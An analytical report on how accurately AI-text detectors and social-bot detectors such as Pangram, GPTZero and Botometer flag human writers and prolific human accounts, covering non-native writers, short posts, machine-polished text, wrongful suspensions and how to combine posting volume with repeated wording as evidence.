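None of this can show that a particular author used a model. If 68% of abstracts involved a model, the mixture equation gives m = 0.58. The word "these" is then 0.58 / 0.33, or about 1.8, times as likely in a model-assisted abstract as in one written without a model. Finding it in an abstract raises the probability of AI help only from 68% to 79%, so about one in five authors who used the word would have had no help. The estimate for the whole field is still good because it doesn't depend on classifying individual abstracts. The best word sets for that estimate are even less useful for judging individuals, since they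 work best when almost every paper contains at least one of the words, including papers written without a model.

### Non-native writers and other false positives

In 2023, the best-known finding about AI-text detectors was that they discriminated against non-native writers. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays for the TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language, and on 88 essays by American 13- and 14-year-olds. The TOEFL essays came from a Chinese education forum. The detectors were nearly perfect on the American essays but wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays on average. Eighteen of the TOEFL essays were flagged by all seven detectors, and 89 by at least one. These figures come from Liang's thesis, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*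 (2025).

The detectors probably flagged the TOEFL essays because their plain vocabulary made them more predictable. When Liang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to make the word choices sound more like a native speaker's, the detectors flagged fewer of the essays, so students could look more human by using a chatbot. When they asked it to simplify the American essays, the detectors flagged more of them.

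Detectors have changed a lot since then, and several independent tests of them now exist. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, collected 1,992 passages written before 2020, in six genres from novels to résumés, and had four models write counterparts. Epoch AI, a research group, tested the detector versions available in June 2026 on 495 passages by 99 established writers and on 297 that newer models wrote from short prompts. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of the sources that AI search engines cite, checked its detectors on 200 human texts from a public benchmark. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, used 5,000 journal abstracts published between 2009 and 2018 and had 23 models rewrite other abstracts from the same journal. Isley, Gaebler and Goel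 (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, tested essays from applicants to an American master's programme, including three years of applications from before ChatGPT could have been used.

| Evaluation | Human texts wrongly flagged | Machine texts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | Pangram 0%, GPTZero 0.7%, Originality.ai 0.1% | Pangram 1–3%, GPTZero 0.3–3%, Originality.ai 3–37%, depending on the model |
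| Epoch AI | Pangram 0%, GPTZero 0%, Originality.ai 4% | Pangram 0%, GPTZero 0.7%, Originality.ai 0.3% |
| *Synthetic Sources?* | Pangram 0%, GPTZero 0% | Pangram 0%, GPTZero 0% |
| Nakajima and Mizuno | Pangram 0.02% | Pangram 6.5–80%, depending on the model |
| Isley and colleagues | Pangram 0.3%, GPTZero 0.8% (share of applicants, with at least five essays each) | not measured |

These rates are far below 61%, though somewhat uncertain. Finding no errors in 200 texts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%, and finding none in 495 with a rate of up to about 0.6%. The samples also lean towards capable writers. Epoch AI's sample included only well-known authors, and Originality.ai still wrongly flagged 10% of their fiction passages.

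Isley and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on non-native writers, finding no higher false positive rate among international applicants or applicants who had to take an English test. That is reassuring, but people who apply to a selective English-language master's programme probably write English better than many of the students in the 2023 study. Some problem may also have persisted after that study, because *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) reports that the May 2026 version of Pangram wrongly flags fewer non-native texts than earlier versions.

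The free detectors remain much worse. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 of them on manuscripts by non-native speakers, before and after a professional editor corrected the English. On manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, the false positive rates before editing ranged from 0% for Binoculars to 100% for a detector based on how highly a model ranks each word. Editing raised Fast-DetectGPT's rate from 25% to 32% but lowered MAGE's from 17% to 8%. The author and the content stayed the same, so these two detectors were responding to the changes in the English.

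Park and colleagues had no native writers for comparison, so their high rates may have little to do with non-native English. One of their detectors, a classifier that OpenAI released in 2019 to detect GPT-2 text, flagged 93% of the manuscripts. A classifier trained on GPT-2 text also flagged 95% of the human passages in Jabarian and Imas's study. But when Chambers and Kelley ran OpenAI's classifier on nearly 60,000 Reddit posts, it flagged only 1.7%. Such a wide gap probably has more to do with how each team ran its detector than with the writing.

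Chambers and Kelley tested whether detectors flag autistic writers more often, as some autistic students and academics had reported. Their detector flagged 1.9% of posts from communities for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from general ones. With all posts cut to 300 words, the figures were 1.7% and 1.2%. The difference is statistically significant but small, and the detector is several generations out of date. They also could not confirm which authors were autistic, and that would tend to hide a difference.

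### Missed texts and what a flag is worth

The same version of Pangram missed none of Epoch AI's plainly prompted passages but up to 80% of the abstracts that Nakajima and Mizuno had models rewrite. The abstracts were shorter than Epoch AI's passages of about 500 words. Their content was also still the human author's, because the models reduced each original abstract to key points and then expanded them. Scientific writing also seems to be hard for detectors. When Epoch AI asked models to imitate a particular author, a simple form of disguise, Pangram missed 25% of the scientific passages but only 1% of the fiction.

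Detection depends most on which model rewrote the text. Pangram missed 6.5% of the abstracts rewritten by OpenAI's GPT-5 and 80% of those rewritten by Meta's Muse-Glimmer. Nakajima and Mizuno also trained their own detectors and set each to wrongly flag 1% of human abstracts. One trained on output from all of OpenAI's earlier models in the study caught only 27% of GPT-5's rewrites. Detectors failed most when a new model's vocabulary differed most from that of its predecessors. Typical model output changes with new releases, so a detector's accuracy on older models may not hold for newer ones.

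Nakajima and Mizuno ran a separate detector for each of the 23 models and flagged an abstract if any detector fired. This caught nearly all the machine-written abstracts, but together the detectors also wrongly flagged 12% of the human ones.

A detector that misses many machine rewrites can still give useful flags. Pangram wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.11%. Even at 0.11%, a flag is about 850 times as likely on a GPT-5 rewrite as on a human abstract, and about 180 times as likely on a Muse-Glimmer rewrite. At the same rate, if 2% of submitted abstracts were machine rewrites, 95% of flags would be right if GPT-5 had done all the rewriting, and 79% if Muse-Glimmer had. A clean result is much weaker evidence of human writing, because Pangram cleared four in five Muse-Glimmer rewrites as well as nearly every human abstract.

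### Short posts and formulaic genres

Most of these tests used texts of a few hundred words, but the typical social media post is much shorter. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, calculated how text length affects detectors that average a score over all the words. Averages of fewer words vary more, just as the share of heads varies more in ten coin tosses than in a thousand. The spread is inversely proportional to the square root of the length, so a text a quarter as long has twice the spread.

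If a detector wrongly flags 1% of human texts that are 200 tokens long (tokens are words or parts of words), its threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above the average human score. For 50-token texts, the standard deviation is twice as large, so the same threshold is only 1.16 standard deviations above the average, and the detector wrongly flags 12% of human texts.

In tests on real text, Janga and Zhan set a threshold at which Binoculars wrongly flagged 5% of human texts at 200 tokens. At the same threshold, it wrongly flagged 29% at ten tokens. A simpler detector, which scores only how probable the words are, flagged just 1% at ten tokens, because short human texts look less predictable to a model. Setting a separate threshold for each length corrects the false positive rate, but short texts still contain less evidence. With the false positive rate fixed at about 5%, Binoculars caught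 59% of machine texts at 200 tokens and 11% at ten.

Commercial detectors do better, but short texts are still a problem. On texts of under 50 words, Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram's false positive rate was mostly zero and at most 2.5% in any genre, while Originality.ai did not score some texts because they were too short. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) found that short texts also cause errors in Kazakh. Its classifier wrongly flagged 27% of 50-word human texts at the usual threshold, and 1.3% after the researchers added shorter training texts and set thresholds by length.

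Moderators can get more evidence by joining an account's posts together, since twenty ten-word posts make a 200-word text. This works only if the same person or model wrote all of them. If an account's owner writes some replies and has a chatbot write others, the account may get a middling score that describes neither the owner's writing nor the chatbot's.

In tests, the best detectors have rarely mistaken formulaic human writing for AI text. Résumés are full of stock phrases, yet Pangram and GPTZero wrongly flagged none of the 192 in Jabarian and Imas's sample, while a detector trained on GPT-2 text wrongly flagged 69%. Each detector used the threshold that worked best on résumés in the same sample, which makes all of them look more accurate than they are. Scientific abstracts are also formulaic, and only one in 5,000 caused a false alarm in Nakajima and Mizuno's test. Neither study tested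 the most repetitive human writing, such as customer-service replies or product listings.

A single threshold for all genres can still be unfair. Janga and Zhan calibrated the simple word-probability detector on a mixture of Wikipedia articles, news and product reviews. On 50-token passages, it wrongly flagged 13% of the Wikipedia text but under 1% of the news. The average error rate was close to their 5% target, but most of the errors would have fallen on people who write in an encyclopedic style.

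### Text that a model polished

If a man has a chatbot write his replies in arguments about cycle lanes, a flag on them is correct. Many people, though, write their own text and ask a model to tidy it up. *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025) tested detectors on human texts that models had improved very slightly. After extremely minor edits by one of Meta's older models, the commercial detectors GPTZero, Pangram and ZeroGPT flagged 65%, 43% and 32% of the texts, respectively.

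*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found much the same with newer versions. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the original 2013–2015 abstracts in its sample. After a model lightly edited the abstracts, Pangram flagged 64% of them and GPTZero 38%.

These flags are correct as evidence that a model changed some of the wording, but not as evidence that a model wrote the paper. An editor who treats a score as the probability that a model wrote the paper will accuse many people who only asked for help with their grammar. This particularly affects non-native English writers. Holzwarth and colleagues estimated that 72% of 2025 papers from countries where most people are not native English speakers involved a model, compared with 37% from mainly English-speaking countries.

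Machine-edited text also differs from machine-written text. Shan and colleagues had three models edit 1,000 human texts in 31 ways, from fixing grammar to adding detail. Machine-written text had higher entropy and greater lexical diversity than human text, but edited text had lower entropy and only slightly greater lexical diversity. Simple style measures could separate edited texts from machine-written ones fairly well, but were much worse at separating them from untouched human texts. Neural detectors built to find editing were better at telling edited texts from untouched ones.

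Some detectors report degrees of AI involvement. Pangram can label a text as AI-assisted, and GPTZero can label it as mixed. Isley and colleagues found that counting "mixed" essays as AI use raised the false positive rate of both detectors, so these labels are less reliable than a plain verdict of human or AI. *MixDetect* (2026) scores each word and multiplies the share of the text that a model edited by how heavily it edited those parts. Light edits to 80% of a text, at an intensity of 0.25, and heavy rewriting of 25%, at an intensity of 0.8, both give 0.2, so readers need the separate scores for share and intensity to tell them apart.

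Mixed authorship may also explain why detectors disagree more on real documents than in tests. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared Pangram and GPTZero on 500 newspaper articles that Pangram had labelled AI-written and 500 that it had labelled human. Even with its "mixed" label counted as AI, GPTZero called 108 of the first group human, and it flagged 10 of the second group as AI. Nobody knows how reporters produced these 118 disputed articles, so the comparison does not show which detector was right.

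### Human readers

People who use chatbots a lot can be very good at spotting machine text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, asked five such people to judge 300 articles, and their majority vote was wrong only once. The five looked for words that models overuse and also considered the formality, originality and clarity of the writing.

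Not everyone has this skill. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to rate how likely essays were to be AI-written. Given one AI-written essay and one human essay, the officers would rate the AI-written one higher about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. The study used GPTZero to determine which essays were AI-written, so any errors by the detector would affect this figure.

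The officers also gave lower marks to essays they thought were AI-written, even after the researchers adjusted for essay quality and for whether GPTZero had flagged the essay. An applicant who writes like a chatbot could therefore lose marks without being accused of using one.

### People who write like models

More people may come to write like chatbots. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) analysed 737,083 hours of podcasts and found that words ChatGPT favours, such as "delve" and "meticulous", surged after its release. It also reports an experiment in which people who had talked with an AI system used its word choices in their later speech.

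Because some podcasters read from scripts that a chatbot may have written, *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) looked only at unscripted conversation, where speakers choose words like "delve" themselves. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), a review, reports that an analysis of 22 million words of such speech found the same shift towards the vocabulary of language models.

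If people write this way too, estimates of AI use will be too high. The calculation for the word "these" assumed that 33% of abstracts would have contained it without language models. If people had picked up the habit and the true figure were 40%, the minimum share of model-assisted abstracts would fall from 25% to 0.10 / 0.60, or 17%. Holzwarth and colleagues acknowledge this risk and note that some authors now avoid words associated with AI writing, which lowers the estimate. They think both effects are small compared with direct use of models.

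This would raise the false positive rate for individuals, but nobody has measured by how much. Almost every human text in the tests above dates from before ChatGPT, because that is the easiest way to be sure no chatbot wrote it. The false positive rates in the table therefore apply to people who had never read a chatbot's prose.

Newer text can't be assumed to be human-written. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Pangram flagged 15% of published abstracts from 2023 to 2025 and GPTZero flagged 9%, compared with none from a decade earlier. Most of the increase probably comes from authors using models, but some could come from authors whose own writing has started to resemble model output. Separating the two would require recent writing known to be human, such as essays students write by hand under supervision.

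## How often are prolific humans mistaken for machines?

Nobody has measured how often prolific humans are mistaken for machines. Doing so would take a large group of very active accounts known to belong to people, and a count of how many a platform or detector flags as automated. The evidence so far comes from individual mistakes that became public and from researchers who checked flagged accounts by hand.

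### Two "Russian bots" in 2018

In March 2018 the British government accused Russia of poisoning Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. The next month, after a chemical attack in Syria, officials told selected journalists that propaganda from Russia-based accounts had increased by up to 4,000%, and named two Twitter accounts. The Guardian's *Russia spread fake news via Twitter bots after Salisbury poisoning* (2018) called both accounts bots. It reported that @Ian56789 had posted 100 times a day for 12 days and reached 23 million users, and that @Partisangirl had posted 2,300 times in the same period, or about 190 times a day, and reached 61 million.

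Both account holders then appeared on video. Mother Jones' *A Murder Plot, a Twitter Mob, and the Strange Unmasking* identified @Ian56789 as Ian Shilling, a retired British IT project manager whose account Twitter had temporarily suspended. The owner of @Partisangirl, a Twitter-verified account, posted a clip saying "I am not a robot; I am a human being." Officials confirmed to Channel 4, a British broadcaster, that the accounts were not bots, and insisted they had never called them automated, only suspicious and part of a wider disinformation campaign. Eight days after publication, The Guardian replaced "bot" with "account".

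The posting rates were probably right. STV News' *Kremlin trolls 'ups cyber campaign against Britain'* gives 1,300 tweets for @Ian56789 from 7 to 19 April, which is 100 a day. Over 16 waking hours a day, Shilling would have had to post about every ten minutes, and the owner of @Partisangirl about every five. His rate is suspicious by DFRLab's cut-offs, and hers is highly suspicious. But someone who spends much of the day on Twitter could manage either, particularly if many of the posts are retweets.

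The other numbers had even less to do with automation. @Ian56789 had about 32,000 followers, so it could have reached 23 million users only if other accounts shared its posts. The 4,000% increase was for propaganda in general, and officials told Channel 4 that their experts had monitored a broad range of accounts, not just automated ones, so it could not be used to show that either of these two accounts was a bot.

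Specialists who studied the account @Ian56789 were right that a person ran it, but some were wrong about who. In March 2018, DFRLab's *#PutinAtWar* pointed out that the profile photo showed a male model, that the owner claimed both to be British and to have voted in the 2012 US election, and that the posts consistently promoted Russian government narratives. It left open whether the account belonged to an organised operation. According to VOA's *Doing the Kremlin's Work*, Ben Nimmo of DFRLab called the account a troll rather than a bot, because an account that argues back is probably not automated. The VOA article concluded, however, that "Ian56" was not a real person and seemed to be the creation of a Russian. Nimmo later told Mother Jones that nobody can be completely certain who is behind an account, even when all the signs are there.

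The videos show that people run the accounts, but not whether those people ever schedule posts. Shilling told the BBC that his tweets were his alone, and that people he talked to privately sometimes asked him to retweet theirs. Nor can an error rate be calculated from two known mistakes without knowing how many very active people the officials did not mistake for bots.

### Supersharers

Some ordinary people post so often that their activity looks like a campaign. *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter* (Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg, 2024) studied 664,391 registered US voters who were active on Twitter around the 2020 presidential election. It defined fake news sites as those that look like news outlets but lack their editorial standards. In the panel, 2,107 people, or 0.3%, posted 80% of the links to these sites. These supersharers posted an average of about 16 links to political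 news a day, including 2.8 to fake news sites.

The researchers built the panel by matching voter records to Twitter profiles with the same full name and location, keeping only names that were unique in that place. Few accounts with invented names would have met these criteria, so the panel probably consists almost entirely of real people. But real people can use software to post for them, and earlier research had suggested that supersharers did.

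*Supplementary Materials for Supersharers of fake news on Twitter* (2024) describes three tests for automation. In one, the researchers drew 100 random accounts with a Botometer score of at least 0.7 out of 1 from each group they compared, and judged blind whether each account's tweets looked automated. If the scores were well calibrated, at least 70% of these accounts should have been automated. Only 7.1% of the high-scoring supersharers looked automated (margin of error 2% to 12%), so about 93% of the flags were wrong.

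Even 7.1% may be too high, because the signs of automation included posting a lot in a short time and an extremely narrow focus, and an enthusiastic human retweeter could show both. The researchers treated this figure as an upper limit for supersharers in general, assuming without checking that automation is no more common among the accounts with lower scores.

They also compared the supersharers' posting times with those of the heaviest sharers of ordinary political news and of a random sample of the panel. They looked at the hour of day, the gaps between posts, and the length and number of sessions, where a session ends after 45 minutes without a post. Supersharers had slightly shorter gaps and longer, more frequent sessions, but their posts did not cluster at unusual times. Comparing whole groups could miss a few automated accounts.

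Finally, the researchers checked who had tweeted from apps that can schedule or automate posts. About 3.5% of supersharers had, compared with nearly 9% of the heaviest sharers of ordinary political news. The supplement gives two figures for the random sample, 6.8% and 4.1%, both higher than the supersharers' rate.

The largest difference was in retweeting. Retweets made up 75% of the average supersharer's tweets, compared with 60% among the heaviest sharers of ordinary news and 33% in the random sample. Only 6% of the average supersharer's tweets were original. Because retweeting takes little effort, Baribi-Bartov and colleagues concluded that persistent manual retweeting was the simplest explanation, though they could not rule out more sophisticated automation.

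The study is good evidence that people can be extremely prolific without software. It does not show that most prolific Twitter accounts belonged to people, because the researchers had built their panel in a way that kept most bots out.

### Botometer's critics and defenders

Most of the research on false positives concerns Botometer. Many studies have counted every account with a score above 0.5 as a bot. Gallwitz and Kreil applied that threshold to accounts whose owners were certainly human, and to some known bots:

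| Accounts | Date of test | Flagged as bots |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the US Congress | April 2018 | 47% |
| Members of the US Congress | May 2019 | 0.4% |
| NASA-related accounts | May 2019 | 10.5% |
| Nobel laureates | May 2019 | 12% |
| Female directors | May 2019 | 14% |
| Reuters journalists | May 2019 | 17.7% |
| Staff of UN Women | May 2019 | 21.9% |
| Staff of dpa, a German news agency | May 2019 | 35.9% |
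| Bots listed by *New Scientist* | May 2019 | 64% |
| Bots collected by Botwiki | May 2019 | 39.3% |

Gallwitz and Kreil suspect that the rate for Congress fell so sharply because Botometer's developers had added the members' accounts to its training data as examples of humans. If so, the 0.4% rate doesn't show how often the tool mistakes other politicians for bots.

How well a flag separates bots from humans depends heavily on which bots and humans are compared. Botometer flagged Botwiki's bots only 1.1 times as often as dpa staff, so a flag would barely have helped tell the two groups apart. It flagged *New Scientist*'s bots about five times as often as Nobel laureates.

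#### Checking the flagged accounts

Public figures are not typical users, so Gallwitz and Kreil also checked flagged accounts from two larger samples. In May 2019 they ran Botometer on the 521,991 accounts that followed a German political party and had tweeted at least once. It scored 270,572 of them (52%) above 0.76, the unusually high threshold used in an earlier study of party followers. Gallwitz and Kreil sorted these accounts by score and examined every 2,500th, 109 in all. They looked for unusual timing and signs of automation in the accounts' conversations, and checked which apps had posted their recent tweets.

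Inspection of a sample of the flagged accounts found no bots, which is compatible with up to about 2.7% of all flagged accounts, or some 7,000, being automated. Even with 7,000 bots, more than 260,000 people would have been wrongly flagged. A bot with irregular timing and convincing replies could also have passed the inspection.

Many of these people had posted very little. More than a fifth of the 109 accounts had posted only one tweet, including one belonging to a woman who had asked Microsoft for help with her account and never received a reply. Long inactivity also seemed to raise an account's Botometer score, and Botometer's website later warned that scores for inactive accounts might be inaccurate.

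The other sample came from a study of tweets about vaccines. Its researchers had counted 197,971 accounts as bots and shared the IDs. Every account had tweeted about vaccines, which excluded most dormant accounts. Gallwitz and Kreil could examine 121 of the 132 accounts they selected, and found that 116 belonged to people or organisations and showed no sign of automation. Many were doctors and researchers tweeting under their real names. The other five used some automation, such as a Dutch feed of job adverts, but none spread anti-vaccine material.

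The most direct evidence on prolific humans comes from a study of tweets about masks that Gallwitz and Kreil summarise. A manual check of 500 random users found no bots, but Botometer had flagged 29 of the users, a false positive rate of 5.8%. Many of those 29 were "simply hyper-active tweeters". The rate among hyperactive users was presumably higher, but calculating it would require knowing how many of them Botometer did not flag.

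#### The replies

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser tested Botometer in 2020 on five datasets of verified bots and verified humans. They concluded that in most studies using it, researchers unknowingly count many humans as bots and many bots as humans. Botometer's developers had trained it on parts of these datasets, which should have made it look more accurate than it would be on other data. According to *Studying Fake News Spreading, Polarisation Dynamics, and Manipulation by Bots* (2021), Rauchfleisch and Kaiser also warned that even cautious thresholds can produce many errors of both kinds. They noted that Botometer's developers advise against using a threshold to separate bots from humans.

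That advice implies that researchers who treated a score as a verdict are partly to blame. It is less useful to moderators, who have to choose a score at which to act.

*Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues, 2023) defends research on social bots. The Botometer developers Yang and Menczer joined them for a 2025 version, which argues that critics tested Botometer on unrepresentative public figures, used shifting definitions of a bot and drew overly broad conclusions. It recommends that researchers have several people check each account in a sample by hand.

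The objection about public figures is fair for members of Congress and Nobel laureates, but not for the party followers or the vaccine sample, which Gallwitz and Kreil drew from all the flagged accounts. Counting every account with any automation as a bot would not change much either, since only five of the 121 accounts in the vaccine sample would qualify. The objection to broad conclusions is stronger. Gallwitz and Kreil argue that readers should ignore any claim about how common bots are unless it comes with a list of accounts, but their own samples cover only two topics on Twitter and one tool.

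### Benchmarks that one question can solve

Platforms keep their own detection tools private, so outsiders rely on detectors like Botometer. Many of these are almost perfect on benchmarks, which are public sets of accounts that researchers have labelled as bot or human. Hays and Schutzman (2023), in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, found that shallow decision trees, which classify an account with a few yes-or-no questions, do nearly as well on most of these benchmarks.

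Fast Company Middle East reports that in one dataset, accounts that had ever liked a tweet were human and the rest were bots. A detector trained on this dataset could look almost perfect and still flag as a bot a person who retweets 100 times a day but never likes a tweet.

Hays and Schutzman also found that detectors performed poorly on datasets they had not been trained on, even when the training data combined several datasets. They concluded that the detectors had mostly learned how each dataset's creators had collected and labelled accounts, not how bots differ from people.

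Cresci and colleagues dispute much of this. They argue that the simple trees relied on information nobody has about a new account, such as the keywords researchers used to collect the human accounts. They also think the peculiarities of each dataset come from the bots. A single operator usually creates a group of bots for one purpose, so they resemble one another. Nobody can draw a random sample of all bots, because nobody knows how many groups exist. The benchmarks also date from 2011 to 2020, and Hays and Schutzman tested only detectors that learn from labelled examples.

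Both sides agree, however, that the performance of detectors trained on labelled accounts depends heavily on which accounts were used, and that these detectors perform poorly on unfamiliar bots. A detector's benchmark accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how accurately it will classify unusually active people, especially if the benchmark's human accounts are mostly ordinary users.

### Wrongful flags in 2026

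On 17 October 2026 Instagram suspended the account of the No Kings Coalition, which organises protests against President Trump, during a day of demonstrations across the United States. The account went offline at about 1:30 p.m. New York time for around 90 minutes. Business Standard's *Claude AI tool triggered No Kings Instagram suspension, says Meta* (2026) reports that the organisers did not regain full access until 5:33 p.m.

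Meta, which owns Instagram, gave two explanations for the suspension. That evening its spokesman, Andy Stone, blamed an automated system that reacts when accounts post, share or comment very often. No Kings replied that it had posted "only a handful of times" in the previous 24 hours (Legum, 2026, *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest*). The next day Stone said that a tool from Anthropic's Claude had been reading profiles, posts and hashtags in intense bursts, at about four times the normal rate, and that these requests looked more like bot traffic than a person browsing. About an hour after the suspension, an automated review had decided it was a mistake.

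If the later explanation is correct, the system was right to suspect software. But the software was reading posts rather than writing them, and the account still belonged to an organisation that could answer for what it published. An organiser who has an AI tool look through hashtags but writes every post herself could produce the same pattern. Four times the normal rate is also a small excess for a prolific human, since the average supersharer posted about 40 times as many political links as the average voter in the panel. That comparison is imperfect because reading differs from posting, and the bursts were probably better evidence of software than the total.

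Stone did not say which Claude tool it was, who was using it or what for. Legum asked Meta whether the Trump administration or its allies had contacted the company about No Kings, and Meta referred him to Stone's post without answering. Legum describes the suspension as the latest in a series of "errors" affecting Trump's critics. The cases he lists don't establish a political motive. To judge that, outsiders would need to know how often Meta makes the same mistake with other equally active accounts.

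In May 2026 Cubbins, a technology reporter, described complaints from people whom X had blocked from posting or replying, with a warning that their request "looks like it might be automated". One user thought X was blocking very active accounts. X was cracking down on AI-generated replies at the time, but the warning is more than a decade old. The complaints, made on Reddit and X, don't show how many people X blocked this way.

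In July, while X was removing 42,000 accounts for automating replies with chatbots, it notified one user that it had marked his account as spam. He requested a review and was back about 12 hours later, according to Search Engine Journal's *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time*. He did not know why X had flagged him, so his case may be unrelated to how much he posted.

### How to measure the rate

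No platform publishes its false positive rate among its most active users. An overall rate would not be enough, because the rate among prolific users could be much higher. In the earlier example, a rule wrongly flagged 2,940 of 98,000 humans, or 3%. If 490 of those flagged were among the 980 most prolific humans, the rule would have flagged half of that group but only about 2.5% of everyone else.

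A platform could estimate the rate for prolific users by checking a few hundred accounts. Suppose 10,000 accounts post more than 50 times a day, and its rule flags 2,000 of them. Staff then check 400 random accounts from the flagged group and 400 from the rest:

| Group | Accounts | Checked | Human among those checked | Estimated humans in group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,000 | 400 | 120 | 600 |
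| Not flagged | 8,000 | 400 | 380 | 7,600 |

The rule flagged about 600 of 8,200 humans, so its false positive rate among prolific users is 7.3%. Given the sample sizes, the true rate is probably between about 6% and 8%. If the staff had checked only flagged accounts, they would have learned that 30% of the flags were wrong, but not how likely the rule is to flag a prolific person. Gallwitz and Kreil's hand checks and the check of high-scoring supersharers have the same limitation.

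The staff would need evidence other than posting rate, or they would repeat the rule's mistakes. A platform's records can show whether posts came through the API or a scheduling tool, and staff can ask account owners how they post. At least two people should judge each account independently, without knowing which accounts the rule flagged. They should also count the accounts that are hard to classify, which Chu and colleagues left out. Otherwise the figures could easily omit a prolific person who sometimes uses a scheduler.

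The staff should also record separately whether software does the posting, whether a model writes the text and whether a person is responsible for the posts. The No Kings suspension would count as a mistake on the third question even if software did the posting and a model wrote the text.

Outsiders cannot see a platform's logs, but they can test a public bot detector on people they know to be real. With a panel like the one built from voter records, they could rank users by activity and count how many the detector flags at each level. Nearly all of the 2,107 supersharers seem to post by hand, so the share who score at least 0.7 on Botometer would be close to the tool's false positive rate for that group.

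Successful appeals give a minimum for the number of wrong flags. If a platform correctly reinstated 300 of the 2,000 flagged accounts in the example, at least 15% of its flags were wrong. The true share would be higher if some wrongly flagged people gave up on their appeals or never made one.

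## Do volume and sameness together make a stronger case?

An account that posts 100 times a day in nearly identical words gives a moderator two reasons to suspect automation. Together they can make a much stronger case than either alone, but only if the repeated wording adds evidence that the posting rate doesn't already provide.

### Multiplying the odds

Suppose again that 2% of a platform's 100,000 accounts are automated, and that high volume and repeated wording each appear in 50% of automated accounts and 5% of human ones. Each signal is then ten times as common among automated accounts as among human ones, which is a likelihood ratio of 10.

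The odds of automation start at 0.0204. High volume multiplies them by 10, to 0.204, a probability of 17%. If repeated wording is independent of volume, it multiplies the odds by 10 again, to 2.04, a probability of 67%. High volume picks out 1,000 automated accounts and 4,900 human ones, and repeated wording narrows these to 500 automated and 245 human accounts.

If every high-volume account also has repeated wording, the repeated wording adds no evidence. All 5,900 accounts show both signals, so the probability that an account is automated stays at 17%.

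Many real cases probably lie in between. The supersharers posted so much largely because they retweeted, which also explains their repeated wording. If 30% of high-volume humans had repeated wording, instead of 5%, then 1,470 humans would show both signals alongside the 500 automated accounts, and the probability that an account with both signals was automated would be only 25%.

Dependence between volume and sameness among automated accounts matters too. If most operators chose either speed or repetition, perhaps only 10% of the high-volume automated accounts would also repeat their wording. That would leave 100 automated accounts and 245 humans with both traits, so the probability that such an account is automated would be 29%. If 80% of the high-volume automated accounts repeated their wording, the probability would be 77%. Independence therefore has to hold separately among humans and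 among automated accounts.

Checking all accounts together can make independent signals look related. In the example with independent signals, 745 accounts show both, but only 348 would be expected to if the signals were unrelated across the whole platform. The excess exists because automated accounts are more likely to show each signal. A link between two signals across a mixed population may therefore mean only that both help identify automated accounts.

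### Checking humans and machines separately

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, tested two AI-text detectors, Binoculars and an open version of Pangram, on 1.77 million English web pages from before 2022, when nearly every flag should be a mistake. Both detectors flagged 5,278 of these pages, against 5,422 expected if their errors were independent. On a benchmark of 2,891 machine-written texts, both flagged 1,670, against 1,512 expected, so each detector was more likely to catch a text that the other caught.

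If the benchmark is a fair guide to web pages, a machine-written page is about 190 times as likely as a human one to be flagged by both detectors. If 2% of pages were machine-written, 80% of the pages flagged by both would be machine-written. Passing both detectors is weaker evidence of human authorship than it would be if their misses were independent, because about 13% of the machine-written texts escaped both, compared with the 8% expected under independence. Visokay and colleagues left Pangram's commercial detector out of their estimates because its misses overlapped heavily with those of the open version, and including it would have counted the same evidence twice.

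The open Pangram detector wrongly flagged more long human-written pages and Binoculars more short ones. This difference may hide some dependence between their errors, since among pages of similar length the two could still tend to wrongly flag the same ones. Both detectors measure sameness, so the test does not show whether volume and sameness are independent.

Sometimes one signal is part of how the other is measured. *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025), a French study of people who share fake news on Twitter, used Botometer to check for bots because these people posted so much. But Botometer's score takes posting activity into account. A manual review of all 272 accounts that scored above 0.4 found only 11 suspected bots, or 4%.

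A second signal may also add little because the first is already very good. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) compared classifiers that used an account's behaviour, its posts' content, or both. Among the least active quarter of accounts, the behaviour classifier scored a random bot above a random human 95.7% of the time, compared with 78.2% for the content classifier and 96.6% for the combination. In the next two quarters, the combination beat behaviour alone by only 0.1 and 0.2 percentage points. Each quarter had only about 180 accounts, so gains this small could be due to chance.

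### Timing and wording on Moltbook

*The Moltbook Illusion* looked for a link between how regularly an agent posted and content markers such as promotional wording. It found almost none, with a Cramer's V of 0.04 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). It concludes that timing and content capture different aspects of human involvement. For example, an owner could have an agent post adverts on a regular schedule, or prompt it at odd hours to write about philosophy.

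The result would look the same if one of the signals measured nothing relevant. The content markers came from simple keyword matching, which the paper concedes may be too crude, and irregular timing can come from a laptop shutting down. If both signals showed that a person was directing the agent, they should usually appear together more often than they would by chance. For example, suppose people direct half of the agents, and each signal appears in 50% of those agents and 5% of the others. Even if the signals were independent within each group, Cramer's V would be about 0.25.

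Neither reading justifies multiplying the likelihood ratios for volume and sameness, because signals that measure different things support different claims, and an uninformative signal has a likelihood ratio of 1.

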